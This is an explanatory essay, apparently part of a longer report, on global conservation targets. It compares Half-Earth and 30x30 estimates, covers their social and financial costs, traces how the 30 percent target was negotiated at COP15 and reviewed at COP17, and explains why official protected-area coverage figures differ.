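Campaigners for protecting half the Earth often describe the science as more settled than these models suggest. Vynne, Cajune and colleagues write in *Preserving nature does not require human displacement* that multiple studies have established a need for conservation across about half of the Earth. Most of them also worked on the Global Deal for Nature. The six studies they cite include the 2017 ecoregion study, which several of them wrote, one about the oceans, and a review by Woodley and colleagues, who concluded that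 no single percentage is correct.

They also cite a global survey of conservation scientists that Woodley, Locke and two colleagues published in 2019. A survey can show that specialists favour large targets, which matters in a negotiation. But the respondents had presumably read the same models and position papers as everyone else, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. The results also depend on who chooses to respond, as with the 2018 poll of Society for Conservation Biology members.

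### Rare species on 1 percent of the land

Some advocates of protecting half the Earth have also produced one of the smallest estimates. In *Conservation Imperatives*, Dinerstein, Joshi and colleagues (2024) looked for the places where extinctions are most likely soon. They combined six maps of rare and threatened species, removed areas that governments already protect, and used satellite data to remove cropland, towns and bare ground. This last step cut the remaining area by 46 percent, leaving 16,825 sites that cover 1.64 million square kilometres, or 1.22 percent of the Earth's land.

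Dinerstein and colleagues argue that protecting the tropical sites, on 0.74 percent of the land in the tropics, could prevent most of the extinctions biologists expect in the near term. Their goal is narrower than the goals behind the larger figures, so the estimates don't conflict. Protecting an orchid's last hillside does little for caribou migration or the Amazon's rainfall, and a population that survives on a few hectares may still die out later. They see the sites as starting points for 30x30.

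Results from Dinerstein and colleagues suggest that governments have been expanding their reserves in the wrong places. They predicted that protected areas created between 2018 and 2023 would cover more than half of the rare-species sites, but those areas covered only 7 percent. Of the remaining sites, 38 percent lie within 2.5 kilometres of an existing protected area, so governments could protect many of them by extending reserves they already run.

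Allan and colleagues also found that the land most urgently in need of protection covers a small area. In their most pessimistic projection, people convert 1.3 million square kilometres, or about 3 percent, of the intact land in the plan to intensive use by 2030. Most of that land is in developing and emerging economies. A government could greatly expand its protected areas without protecting any of it.

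### Counting the people

A model that minimises area will select crowded land if rare species live there. In 2019 Schleicher, Zaehringer and colleagues estimated how many people live on the land that Half-Earth would need, in *Protecting half the planet could directly affect over one billion people*. Wilson had never said exactly where his half would be, so they used the ecoregions from the 2017 study. Within each ecoregion they started with the existing protected areas and added squares of about five by five kilometres, beginning with those that people had altered least, until they reached half its area.

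The total was just over a billion people: 247 million in existing protected areas and 760 million on the new land. Just over half of the 760 million lived in lower-middle-income countries and only 6 percent in rich ones. Schleicher and colleagues meant this to be a low estimate. They chose the emptiest land available and did not count people outside the boundaries who might lose access to firewood or grazing. In some ecoregions, though, even the least altered half included heavily built-up places, such as parts of London.

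Vynne and colleagues replied that nobody had proposed this plan. The 2017 study had said that protecting half was neither feasible nor desirable in ecoregions where extensive farming feeds people, and its maps left out cities and towns. They wrote that Schleicher's method would protect half of India's major ecoregions, while their own would cover only the remaining natural land, 12.3 percent of the country.

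They are right about what the 2017 study said. But Schleicher and colleagues had also run their calculation without the ecoregions that have almost no natural habitat left, and in that version 170 million people lived on the new land. The reply doesn't discuss this figure. It also says Schleicher and colleagues concluded that a billion people would be displaced, when they had written only that these people would be "directly affected". People who live in a protected area may be evicted, as many have been, or they may face new limits on hunting and farming, or hardly any change.

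Maps that exclude towns still include land that people depend on, because many people herd animals or gather food in places that satellites classify as natural. *Social implications of the 30×30 global conservation target* (Fajardo, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) uses the newest large model to give some idea of how many. It sets out three ways to expand protected areas from the existing 17 percent of land to 30 percent.

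For the first, they selected land for its species. They reversed the minimum-set problem, since governments had by then fixed the share of land at 30 percent, and used a computer to find the 30 percent that would leave species least short of their targets. For the second, they chose the land that supplies the most benefits to people, using the rankings of Neugarten and colleagues. For the third, they chose territories governed by Indigenous peoples and other traditional communities that were still in a fairly natural state.

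| Plan | Share of land | People living on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing protected areas and OECMs | 17 percent | 396 million | Fajardo and colleagues |
| 30x30, Indigenous and traditional territories | 30 percent | 517 million | Fajardo and colleagues |
| 30x30, benefits to people | 30 percent | 1 billion | Fajardo and colleagues |
| 30x30, species | 30 percent | 2.2 billion | Fajardo and colleagues |
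| Intact land, key sites and species targets | 44 percent | 1.9 billion | Allan and colleagues |
| Half of every ecoregion, least altered land first | About 50 percent | Just over 1 billion | Schleicher and colleagues |

The number of people affected depends more on which land is reserved than on how much. Reserving 30 percent of land, chosen to protect species, would affect about twice as many people as reserving the least populated half. The wild half that Pimm and colleagues criticised is also the kind of plan that would affect the fewest people.

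The counts are rough. Fajardo and colleagues found 396 million people in existing protected and conserved areas, while Schleicher and colleagues had found 247 million in protected areas a few years earlier. Part of the gap may come from method, because the later study included OECMs and treated a whole 25-square-kilometre square as protected if at least half of it was. The figure for Indigenous territories is low partly because Fajardo and colleagues left out land that people had modified more than slightly, then removed squares at random to bring the total down from 36 percent to 30.

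A plan that affects few people may still affect those most exposed to harm. On the land the Indigenous plan would add, 61 percent of residents live in places with a low score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and health, compared with 11 percent under the species plan. In the tropical part of the Indigenous plan, 91 percent of people belong to households that gather wild food or materials. These communities might gain from the target if governments recognised their control of their land, but they could lose most of their living if governments imposed ordinary park rules. Fajardo and colleagues decline to name a socially best plan because, they say, the choice depends on values.

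The burden also falls unevenly between countries. Under Allan and colleagues' plan, 86 percent of Costa Rica's land and 84 percent of Canada's would need conservation attention, compared with 33 percent of Europe's. Canada's share is largely empty northern land, so Canada would probably find this much easier than Costa Rica. Neugarten and colleagues point out that if every country had to conserve the same percentage, meeting the same targets would take more land in total, because species are so concentrated in a few countries. According to Mongabay's *Latest plan for the planet calls for protecting 44% of land* (2022), Allan and colleagues accepted that a fair division "will often entail compromise on the conservation side".

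### Food and money

Zia Mehrabi, Erle Ellis and Navin Ramankutty estimated in 2018 that protecting half of the world's ecoregions could eliminate between 3 and 29 percent of food calories from crops, depending on the conservation strategy. The range is wide because planners can often protect half of a region without taking much of its best farmland, but not everywhere.

Fajardo and colleagues found a similar spread for 30x30, with farmland making up about 61 percent of the new land in their species plan, 55 percent in the benefits plan and 8 percent in the Indigenous plan. Farming can continue inside a protected area, as sheep grazing does in the Lake District. But an intensively farmed field may hold few of the species it was chosen to protect, in which case farmers would have to change how they work or restore some of the land.

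Leaving out farmland altogether doesn't solve the problem, because the smaller area protects too little habitat for many species. When Allan and colleagues excluded farmland, their plan shrank by about 700,000 square kilometres but could no longer meet the targets for 5,182 species, about one in seven. Much of those species' former habitat is now under crops.

Neugarten and colleagues found that 37 percent of their priority area was highly suitable for farming, mining, oil and gas, renewable energy or urban growth. Renewable energy had the largest overlap, at 10 percent. Land counted as highly suitable if it ranked in roughly the top quarter within its country for a given use, so every country has some by definition. The overlap shows where conflicts could arise but is weak evidence of how many will.

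In the most widely cited estimate, Anthony Waldron and colleagues calculated in 2020 that protecting 30 percent of land and sea would cost $103 billion to $178 billion a year. The world was then spending about $24 billion. Most of the increase would go toward properly managing new and existing protected areas and compensating people for what they give up.

Dinerstein and colleagues used the prices of past land deals to estimate the cost of buying their small rare-species sites in the tropics. They collected prices from 1,016 conservation projects between 2008 and 2022 in which charities had bought or leased land, and kept the 833 with complete records. From these they estimated how the price per hectare varied with the region, the size of the purchase and the wealth of the country, and then simulated the purchase of all the tropical sites 10,000 times. The average total cost was 169 billion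 dollars, with a 90 percent range of 146 to 228 billion. Spread over five years, the average comes to about 34 billion a year.

Real land prices are a better basis than guesses about what a hectare could earn as pasture, which earlier global estimates relied on. Even real prices may be too low, because charities buy from owners who are willing to sell, and a buyer who needed one particular hillside would have less bargaining power. The estimate includes legal fees but not the cost of rangers afterwards. Where the projects had leased land, Dinerstein and colleagues priced ten years of the lease, though endangered species will need the land for longer.

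### Half-Earth or Whole Earth

Bram Büscher and colleagues, mostly social scientists who study conservation, rejected the Half-Earth proposal in the journal *Oryx* in 2017. They argued that reserving half of the planet would greatly harm the people living there, many of them poor, who have done little to cause extinctions. They also thought it wouldn't work, because protecting half of the Earth would do nothing to reduce the demand for beef, timber and metals that destroys habitat, and Half-Earth's supporters had said little about how people would live in the other half. Büscher and colleagues wanted conservationists to confront inequality, consumption and economic growth across the whole Earth instead.

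The philosopher Philip Cafaro and colleagues replied in the same journal that Büscher's group had a one-sided idea of justice, which considered what people owe each other but neglected what they owe other species. Those species lose their habitat and often go extinct when humans take nearly all the land. Cafaro's group agreed that people should consume less and added that the human population should eventually shrink. But they saw no reason to choose between these changes and large reserves, since wild animals would need somewhere to live however little people consumed.

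The land-use projections that Allan and colleagues used offer some support to both sides. By 2050, people would convert about 2.2 million square kilometres of the plan's intact land if rival countries regulate land poorly, but about 320,000 if the world moves toward sustainability. The plan is the same size in both projections, so the sevenfold difference comes from how people live and govern themselves, much as Büscher and colleagues would expect. Allan and colleagues add that demand in rich countries drives much of the clearing in poor ones. But even in the more sustainable future, which Büscher's group would presumably prefer, people would clear an area larger than Italy.

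Models can't settle the objection about injustice as easily, because it depends on what happens to people after someone draws the boundary. Supporters of protecting half the land can answer it by promising, as Vynne and colleagues do, that residents will stay and make the decisions. But as with Wilson's landmark ranches, land that people use freely may not keep all of its species. Fajardo and colleagues found the same tension in the official target. They concluded that governments will have to avoid strict, top-down protection on most of the new land because so many people live there, although some species may not survive without such protection.

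## How negotiators arrived at 30 percent

Governments had to choose a percentage even though models gave different results. In December 2019, experts at a workshop near Montreal on area-based conservation measures (ABCM) discussed what should replace Aichi Target 11, the 2010 target for protected areas. Their briefing paper, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Background Note for the ABCM Thematic Workshop* (2019), reported that recommended coverage ranged from 10 to 100 percent, depending on the species and landscapes studied. It also listed eight criticisms of percentage targets, including that governments would protect large, cheap places of little importance to wildlife.

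Five weeks later, the two officials chairing the negotiations, from Canada and Uganda, circulated a draft with a 30 percent target. Governments adopted that target three years later. The range in the research was too wide to single out 30 percent, so the negotiations must explain most of the choice.

### What Aichi Target 11 achieved

Aichi Target 11 called for protecting at least 17 percent of land and 10 percent of coasts and seas. Protected Planet, the website of the official database, lists six further requirements. The reserves had to cover important places for biodiversity, include a representative sample of species and ecosystems, connect with each other, fit into the surrounding landscape, and be managed effectively and equitably. The Convention's secretariat called the target indivisible, so in principle a government couldn't meet it through area alone.

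The UN's monitoring centre and IUCN published the final results in May 2021. Governments had reported protecting 22.5 million square kilometres of land (16.64 percent) and 28.1 million of sea (7.74 percent). The announcement, posted on the European Commission's development site as *World met target for protected area coverage on land* (Capacity4dev, 2021), counted the land target as met because many existing reserves were missing from the database. MacKinnon (2021), of IUCN's commission on protected areas, expected late reports to show that the marine target had been met too. That was optimistic, since marine coverage was still only about 10 percent in May 2026.

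Even so, governments had added 21 million square kilometres in ten years, 42 percent of the total area then protected or conserved. Some of this came from counting existing land differently. Canada, Algeria and the Philippines each reached one of the two percentage targets by counting OECMs.

The results on quality were much worse. A third of Key Biodiversity Areas had no protection, and less than 8 percent of the world's land was both protected and connected to other reserves. The Convention's own 2020 report found that governments had fully met none of the 20 Aichi targets, according to *COP15* (2022), an account of the Montreal talks by the climate news site Carbon Brief.

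Supporters of a larger percentage could argue that governments had at least made progress on the numerical part of the target, while critics could cite the same results as evidence that governments focus on area and neglect everything else. The results can't settle this disagreement because no one knows how much land governments would have protected without a number.

### From half to 30 percent

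The 30 percent target came to the Convention as a step toward protecting and restoring half of the Earth. Before the Global Deal for Nature appeared in April 2019, five American organisations, including the National Geographic Society and the Wyss Foundation, sent governments a two-page submission called *2050 CBD Vision*. As a milestone toward that goal, they asked for 30 percent to be in protected areas by 2030, with another 20 percent in OECMs. They also wanted a minimum for every ecoregion, regardless of country.

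The National Geographic Society then helped the Norwegian government pay for the December 2019 workshop, which suggests that the campaigners had good access. The funding doesn't show that the society chose the number, since governments nominated experts to attend and the workshop had no power to negotiate.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Zero Draft of the Post-2020 Global Biodiversity Framework* (2020), released on 6 January, proposed protecting at least 60 percent of the most important sites and at least 30 percent of land and sea, with at least 10 percent under strict protection. The co-chairs put all three figures in square brackets, which usually mark text that governments haven't agreed on, and wrote that consultations and scientific work would inform the final numbers.

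Campaign for Nature, which lobbied for 30x30, called the wording "confusing" and objected to how little strict protection it included. The *Post-2020 Framework* from the online campaign group Avaaz instead proposed conserving at least half of all land, fresh water and sea by 2030. Protected areas and OECMs would make up 30 percent, and governments would choose another 20 percent for carbon storage, water and livelihoods. Avaaz cited a petition with 2.3 million signatures and the 2019 survey of conservation scientists.

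The two proposals for half used "30 percent" differently. The earlier submission, from five organisations, counted only protected areas toward the 30 percent and put other effective area-based conservation measures (OECMs), such as army ranges, in an additional 20 percent. Avaaz counted OECMs toward the 30 percent. Governments eventually adopted a 30 percent target that includes OECMs, without the additional 20 percent.

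In January 2021, 50 countries led by Costa Rica and France launched the High Ambition Coalition for Nature and People to promote the smaller target, 30x30. Britain, which had started a separate alliance for 30 percent of the ocean in 2020, joined as ocean co-chair. By March 2022, 91 countries supported the target, and by mid-December, 116 did. About 80 members of the Convention had still not endorsed it publicly.

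The 50 percent target seems to have dropped out of the negotiations early, without a formal decision against it. The co-chairs had bracketed 30 percent, not 50, and by the time ministers met in Montreal the coalition was working to keep 30 from being weakened. Because the process ran on consensus, a larger number would have been even harder to agree on, especially when many of the countries with the most wildlife were already asking who would pay. Campaigners had also made 30 percent easy to accept by presenting it as a step toward 50.

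Governments never committed to reserving another 20 percent on top of the 30. The zero draft had a provisional goal of increasing the area and integrity of ecosystems by at least 20 percent by 2050, but in the final text governments promised only to increase the area of natural ecosystems "substantially". Other targets serve some of the purposes of the extra share without reserving more land or sea. They call for planning the use of all land and sea, bringing the loss of important areas "close to zero", and having 30 percent of degraded ecosystems under restoration.

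Carbon Brief notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had given a range of 30 to 50 percent in February 2022, so governments chose the bottom of it. Both sides compared the nature targets with the goals from the climate talks, where governments had agreed to keep warming well below 2 degrees and to try for 1.5. Canada's environment minister, Steven Guilbeault, called 30x30 and the aim of reversing nature loss "our 1.5C". Karl Burkart of the campaign group One Earth thought 30 percent was more like the 2-degree goal and 50 percent like the 1.5-degree one.

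IUCN's director general, Bruno Oberle, asked governments for 30 percent in May 2021. At the union's congress in Marseille that September, members passed a motion that also called for at least 30 percent by 2030, but recognised that protecting, conserving and restoring half or more of the planet was probably necessary. IUCN's motions do not bind its member governments.

### Two weeks in Montreal

By May 2022 the draft no longer included figures for important sites and strict protection. The Guernsey Financial Services Commission's summary, *Draft Post-2020 Global Biodiversity Framework's 2030 Action Targets* (2022), gives a target of at least 30 percent of land and of sea, with requirements on management and connection much like those of 2010.

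The final talks opened in Montreal in December 2022, two years late because of the pandemic. The Irish Times' *Cop15 deal secured to halt destruction of Earth's ecosystems* (2022) reports that European Union members and other northern countries pushed for ambitious conservation targets, and that Canada, the co-host, tied the summit's success to 30x30. But negotiators did not discuss the 30 percent figure before ministers arrived on 16 December. There were rumours that Turkey, Brazil or China might try to block or weaken it.

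The 30 percent figure reappeared on 18 December in a draft from the Chinese presidency. Readers noticed that the new wording could mean 30 percent of land and sea combined. The sea covers about 71 percent of the planet, so governments could have met a combined target by conserving roughly 42 percent of the ocean and no land. The final version lists land and sea separately.

Negotiators also debated whether to include inland and coastal waters, according to WWF-Canada's *We are nature*. They included both, but grouped rivers and lakes with land. Governments can therefore meet the 30 percent target for "terrestrial and inland water areas" while protecting much less than 30 percent of the world's fresh water.

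It's hard to say who wrote the last changes. *United Nations Biodiversity Conference* (2022), a detailed record by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, describes a closed meeting of delegation heads on 18 December, followed by hours of informal consultations. Some participants wondered how hundreds of disputed passages had been settled, and by whom. Settling the text this way let governments that had declared "red lines" accept a finished package without visibly giving way on any one of them.

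### Target 3 clause by clause

The table compares the 2010 target with the zero draft and with the final text in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022).

| | Aichi Target 11, 2010 | Zero draft, January 2020 (figures provisional) | Target 3, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | At least 17 percent | At least 30 percent of land and sea areas | At least 30 percent |
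| Sea | At least 10 percent | At least 30 percent of land and sea areas | At least 30 percent |
| Most important sites | Priority, no figure | At least 60 percent of them | Priority, no figure |
| Strict protection | No mention | At least 10 percent | No mention |
| Management | Effective and equitable | No mention | Effective, with equitable governance |
| Indigenous territories and rights | No mention | No mention in this target | Recognition and respect |
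| Sustainable use | No mention | No mention in this target | Allowed where consistent with conservation |

The target is "at least" 30 percent, as the 2010 target was "at least" 17 percent. Advocates of protecting half the Earth can therefore support it without contradicting themselves. In practice, 30 percent is also the only figure anyone will use to measure governments in 2030.

The 30 percent is a global total. As with every target in the framework, each member contributes according to its "national circumstances, priorities and capabilities", so no country has clearly failed to do its part if the total falls short. The five organisations had asked instead for a minimum in each ecoregion, which would have directed protection to particular places. Governments agreed only that the whole system should be "ecologically representative".

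Conservationists did get a reference to places of particular importance for biodiversity. One observer explained to Carbon Brief that protecting a small piece of the Brazilian Pantanal, a wetland with many highly localised species, would prevent far more extinctions than protecting a small piece of Russian tundra. But without the zero draft's 60 percent, a government can choose the tundra and still add just as much to the total.

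The obvious fix after Aichi was to require effective management. The target calls for areas that are "effectively conserved and managed", which, under Convention on Biological Diversity guidance, requires suitable objectives, adequate resources and consistent monitoring. But governments did not set a minimum standard for an area to count, and they had already dropped the requirement for strict protection.

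The clauses on Indigenous peoples are the largest addition to the 2010 text. Indigenous groups, working through the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity, had warned that the target could displace people. They won recognition of "indigenous and traditional territories" and respect for their rights over those territories. The forum was satisfied enough to urge governments not to reopen the text, though one of its representatives, Viviana Figueroa, asked how countries would make sure they met the targets.

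Governments also kept some discretion over Indigenous territories, recognising them only "where applicable" and tying consent to national legislation as well as to international human rights law. The Convention's guidance treats these territories as a third way to reach the target, but the target's wording leaves unclear whether a territory can count toward the 30 percent without becoming a protected area or an OECM.

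"Sustainable use" entered the target in the presidency's draft of 18 December. Conservation groups opposed the phrase, fearing that governments would use it to permit development inside reserves. Indigenous groups had reason to want wording like this, since many of their members hunt, fish and gather on the land in question, and governments have often treated this as a crime. The final text allows sustainable use "where appropriate" if it is "fully consistent with conservation outcomes". The guidance gives hunting, fishing, gathering and tourism as examples and describes the permitted activities as limited and non-industrial. The target itself does not include those limits, so a government that wants to allow logging could argue that it is sustainable.

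### The price of agreement

Most of the species that the target is meant to protect live in developing countries, which would also have to do most of the protecting. Their negotiators were unwilling to accept ambitious targets without money, and richer countries were unwilling to promise money without ambitious targets. Earth Negotiations Bulletin compares this to the chicken and the egg.

In June 2022 Brazil proposed a new global biodiversity fund, and developing countries asked for 100 billion dollars a year. The European Union and Britain opposed a new fund. At four in the morning on 14 December, developing countries walked out of the finance talks. The next day, a group that included the African countries, Brazil, India and Indonesia said they would bear a heavier burden than others in carrying out the framework, and that private money could not replace what rich countries owed under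 the treaty.

Developing countries got much less than they had asked for. Under Target 19, governments aim to raise at least 200 billion dollars a year by 2030 from public and private sources, both domestic and international. Within that total, developed countries and any others that volunteer are to provide developing countries with at least 20 billion a year by 2025 and 30 billion by 2030. Governments did not create an independent fund but asked the Global Environment Facility, which had existed since the early 1990s, to set up a special trust fund.

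These sums are for all 23 targets. Waldron and colleagues estimated that 30x30 alone would cost more than 100 billion dollars a year, so developing countries would have to find most of the money at home or from private investors even if rich countries paid in full.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has one of the world's three largest rainforests, objected to the finance provisions. When the package came before the full meeting in the early hours of 19 December, the country's delegate said they left him "unable to support the adoption" of the framework in its current state. Mexico appealed for flexibility, to applause. After a short break, the meeting's president, Huang Runqiu, announced that it would approve all six documents together, saw no immediate objection, and brought down the gavel.

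Congo, Cameroon and Uganda protested about the procedure. The secretariat replied that the meeting had followed the rules, because delegates had made comments but no formal objection. This was a narrow reading of what the Congolese delegate had said, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes the adoption as going "against the stated objection of one party". Later that day Congo's environment minister, Ève Bazaiba, congratulated the meeting and asked only that the record include her country's reservations about finance. Congo's objection had been about finance, and there is no sign that it opposed the 30 percent target.

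### What governments have to do

The framework is not legally binding, though the treaty behind it is. In Montreal, governments agreed to revise their national biodiversity plans by the next COP, in 2024, and to report twice on their progress using a common set of indicators. The Convention on Biological Diversity's official announcement, *COP15*, gives the reporting deadlines as late February 2026 and late June 2029. The COP then reviews collective progress at COP17 and COP19.

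A shared set of indicators is an improvement because it lets outsiders compare countries. The weak point is the response to a bad review. In the zero draft, the co-chairs suggested a decision urging governments to adjust their national targets "as necessary" in light of each global review. In the final text, governments "may" take the results into account. Governments also agreed that the process would be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and would respect national sovereignty.

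Clement Metivier of the conservation group WWF welcomed the reviews but regretted that raising ambition afterwards was "only voluntary". A negotiator who worked on the text insisted to Carbon Brief that no stricter legal terms had been possible. That may well be true, since members had to agree to any penalty they might later face.

### The first global review

Governments carried out the first review at COP17 in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), they noted "with deep concern" that they would miss the 2030 targets unless they rapidly accelerated their efforts, and they urged one another to do more.

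Developed countries had already missed the first finance target of 20 billion dollars a year by 2025. Delegates in Yerevan pointed to falling aid budgets and to a 27 percent drop in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030. According to Eco-Business' *Nature funding falls for second year*, support for protected and conserved areas also fell, from more than 1.2 billion dollars in 2023 to 1 billion in 2025. Developing countries had accepted the 30 percent target partly in return for finance, so the shortfall weakens the case for holding them to it.

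Much of the argument in Yerevan was about who should pay. Some large economies wanted to add emerging economies to the list of donors. Governments agreed to let countries that want to join the list "signal interest" in confidential talks before COP18. They also agreed on criteria for a permanent financial mechanism after 2030, but did not immediately create the separate fund that countries rich in wildlife had wanted since 2022.

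The meeting's main political agreement, the Yerevan Pathway, sets priorities for the remaining four years. Global Issues' *COP17* (2026), which carries the United Nations' own report, describes it as a call to tackle harmful subsidies, increase support for developing countries, align national budgets with the framework, and improve monitoring. Governments and other funders announced nearly $2 billion in new funding, about a tenth of what developed countries had promised to provide each year.

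COP18 will meet in Quito in 2028. The second global review is due at COP19. On the usual two-year schedule, COP19 would meet in 2030, which would give governments little or no time to act on the review's findings.

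## What the official coverage figures count

Official coverage stood at 18.45 percent of land and 10.03 percent of sea in August 2026, according to Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas*. In September a campaign group put the land figure at about 20 percent, and in October an international team estimated in *Nature* that people already manage nearly 27 percent of land for conservation. British charities think only about a fifth of the land reported for the UK is properly protected. These figures differ mostly because people disagree about which places to count.

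### How a site enters the database

Whoever runs a site usually reports it. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global trends in conserved areas* (2026), government agencies report national and regional sites, while charities and communities may report land they own or manage. International bodies add World Heritage Sites and wetlands listed under a separate treaty. Either the national government approves an entry or experts review it, as Sykes, O'Neill and colleagues explain in *Developing a framework to improve global estimates of conservation area coverage*.

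The UN's monitoring centre publishes a new version of the database every month. In the October 2025 release, for example, Peru added two protected areas and one OECM, a conservation concession called Lago Preto Paredón (Protected Planet, 2025). But the centre may wait five years before asking a government for an update, so some countries' records are much older than others'.

To calculate coverage, the centre first removes sites that governments have only proposed, and sites with neither a mapped boundary nor a stated size. It also leaves out UNESCO's biosphere reserves, because many have outer zones without legal protection, though it includes any reported as OECMs. If it knows a site's location and size but not its shape, it draws a circle of that size on the map, which may include a town or overlap a neighbouring park. It then merges all the boundaries, so that land in both a national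 park and a World Heritage Site counts only once, and divides the total by the area of the world's land (134.8 million square kilometres) or sea (362.8 million).

The land figure excludes Antarctica, which belongs to no country, so governments can't raise the global percentage by protecting all of it, the trick Locke had in mind. If the centre counted the continent's roughly 14 million square kilometres as land but none of it as protected, coverage would fall from 18.4 to about 16.7 percent.

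Outsiders can't fully reproduce the official figure, because some governments don't allow the centre to publish their data. Sykes and colleagues used the public version from May 2021, which lacked most protected areas in China and India, and got 15.25 percent of land. The official series gives 16.6 percent for that year.

Environment and Climate Change Canada warns that coverage figures don't indicate how well people manage the areas counted or whether they enforce the rules.

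### Coverage in 2026

Between 2024 and June 2026, official coverage rose from 17.6 to 18.4 percent of land and from 8.5 to 10.0 percent of sea. In *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026), IUCN welcomed the marine figure in April because it meant governments had met their 2010 promise of 10 percent, six years late.

Governments and others had reported 24.8 million square kilometres of land by June, and reaching 30 percent would take about 40.4 million. The remaining 15.6 million is more than they have added since 1990. At sea, the protected area would have to triple. Nearly all of it is in national waters, where coverage is 23.2 percent, compared with 1.4 percent on the high seas. Without new reserves on the high seas, governments would have to protect about three quarters of national waters to reach 30 percent. A treaty that came into force in January 2026 includes a procedure for creating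 reserves in international waters.

The 20 percent figure for land comes from Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026). The group's website, *30x30 Assessment*, gives 19.6 percent. The website uses a total land area of 130.0 million square kilometres for at least one of its measures, and this smaller denominator may explain part of the gap with the official figure. Dividing the official 24.8 million square kilometres by 130.0 million gives 19.1 percent.

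The campaign and its partners also expect existing national commitments to bring coverage to about 27 percent of land and 12 percent of sea by 2030, according to Together for the Ocean's *New analysis finds protecting 30% of the planet by 2030 remains within reach* (2026). The *Nature* estimate is also about 27 percent, but it describes present coverage. Adding the two could count some land twice, since governments may plan to meet some of their commitments by reporting land that the *Nature* team has already counted.

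### The estimate of 27 percent

The *Nature* team, led by Helen O'Neill, counted places that appear in national or local records but not in the world database. FIU News' *Nearly 27% of Earth's land is managed for conservation* (2026) reports that the team examined data from 25 countries and territories, and that Indigenous communities, private landowners and local organisations manage many of the overlooked areas. Some of these areas are sacred sites and watershed reserves (Cornwall, *We’re way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew*, 2026). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *دراسة تكشف مفاجأة* (2026) gives the team's total as 26.8 percent of the world's land, compared with an official 18.5 percent. The difference is about 11 million square kilometres, an area larger than Canada.

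In the earlier paper with Sykes, O'Neill and several colleagues had worked out a way to choose countries. Collecting national records is slow, so they wanted the smallest sample that still resembled the world as a whole. They treated this as a minimum-set problem, with countries in place of parcels of land. They listed ten factors that affect where species live or where people create reserves, such as income, population density and elevation, and divided them into 89 categories. A computer then searched for the smallest group of countries that contained at least 10 percent of the world's land in each category.

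The best answer used 25 countries and territories, including Brazil, China, India, Russia and the United States, but only some provinces or states of the larger ones. The computer then picked squares of 100 by 100 kilometres within them that together made up about 11 percent of the world's land. Picking squares at random would have required records from about 162 countries. The *Nature* study probably used much the same sample, since scientists from Argentina, Sudan, Tanzania and other places on the earlier list co-wrote it.

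A sample like this can mislead if it's better protected than the rest of the world. Sykes and colleagues checked their squares against the public database and found coverage of 15.97 percent, compared with 15.25 percent worldwide. They suggested correcting for the difference. Without a correction, it would explain only about one of the eight percentage points between the official figure and the new one.

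The definition of conservation probably matters more. The monitoring centre counts a place only if it meets the international definition of a protected area or an OECM, and some of the land "managed in some form for conservation" might meet neither. Still, Heather Bingham, who runs Protected Planet at the centre, co-wrote the study, which suggests that the centre takes the omissions seriously. Another co-author, Bob Smith, wants the official count to include the areas already in national databases.

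| Estimate | Date | Land | Sea | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and Climate Change Canada, from the world database | 2024 | 17.6 percent | 8.5 percent | Reported protected areas and OECMs |
| Protected Planet | August 2026 | 17.36 percent | 9.81 percent | Reported protected areas only |
| Protected Planet | August 2026 | 18.45 percent | 10.03 percent | Reported protected areas and OECMs |
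| Campaign for Nature | September 2026 | About 20 percent | About 10 percent | Protected and conserved areas, possibly with a smaller total for land |
| *Nature* study | October 2026 | 26.8 percent | No estimate | Reported areas plus others in national and local records |

Differences in date explain less than one percentage point of the spread in the land figures, and differences in the denominator explain perhaps another half point. Nearly all of the rest comes from places that only the *Nature* team counted. If the team is right, coverage on land is about 3 points short of 30 percent instead of nearly 12, though the higher count adds no habitat.

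Even with the extra land, 51 of the 173 ecological regions in the study still had less than 10 percent of their land under protection. Remote and mountainous regions were often well protected, while grasslands and shrublands were poorly protected.

### The British case

In 2020 the British government pledged to protect 30 percent of the UK's land by 2030. At the time, 9.04 percent of Britain's land had a legal status that required protecting its biodiversity. But the government also counted the 17.67 percent in protected landscapes, mainly national parks and areas of outstanding natural beauty. Together these came to 26.7 percent, so ministers could say they needed only about 3 more percentage points, rather than the roughly 21 they would have needed if they had counted only the first group.

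Protected landscapes are IUCN's category V, so international rules allowed the government to count them. But Parliament created them largely for scenery and public enjoyment, and much of the land is ordinary private farmland. A sheep farm in a national park may have no more wildlife than one just outside it.

The world database still includes these landscapes. In June 2026 it listed 28.6 percent of the UK's land and 46.8 percent of its waters as conserved, close to the country's target on land and well past it at sea. *Quantifying roadless areas and fragmentation in the context of wildlife-vehicle collision risk* gives a similar figure, about 27 percent of Great Britain's land, and reports that strict nature reserves, IUCN's strictest category, made up 0.003 percent of the country's roadless land.

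*Not adding up*, published in 2025 by the environmental charity coalition Wildlife and Countryside Link, gives a very different figure, with about 6 percent of UK land effectively conserved and managed for nature. In England, 2.83 percent of land is both protected and in good condition.

These charities campaign for stronger protection, and they chose a demanding test. A damaged peat bog that its owners are carefully restoring would add nothing to the English figure because it isn't yet in good condition, even though protecting damaged land is often sensible. But the official figure is too lenient, because it counts a bog in full whether or not anyone restores it. The true contribution to wildlife presumably lies between 6 and 28.6 percent, and probably much nearer the lower end, since most of the difference is farmed landscape.

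In 2026 the government published a plan for reaching the 30 percent target in England. Holder reported in *30x30*, for the news site BusinessGreen, that environmental groups feared the plan was far too weak. The Wildlife Trusts repeated the warning in *New report finds UK off track to halt and reverse nature loss* before COP17 that October.

Denmark's official figures, like Britain's, have been challenged. The country reports 15 percent of its land and 29 percent of its sea as protected, largely because it counts every site in Natura 2000, the European Union's network of reserves. In *Identifying conservation gaps*, the academic researchers Pedersen, Petersen and colleagues assessed what protection those sites actually receive and accepted only 1.7 percent of the land and 1.9 percent of the sea. That is a bigger cut than the charities made to Britain's figures.

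### Ecosystems, species and management

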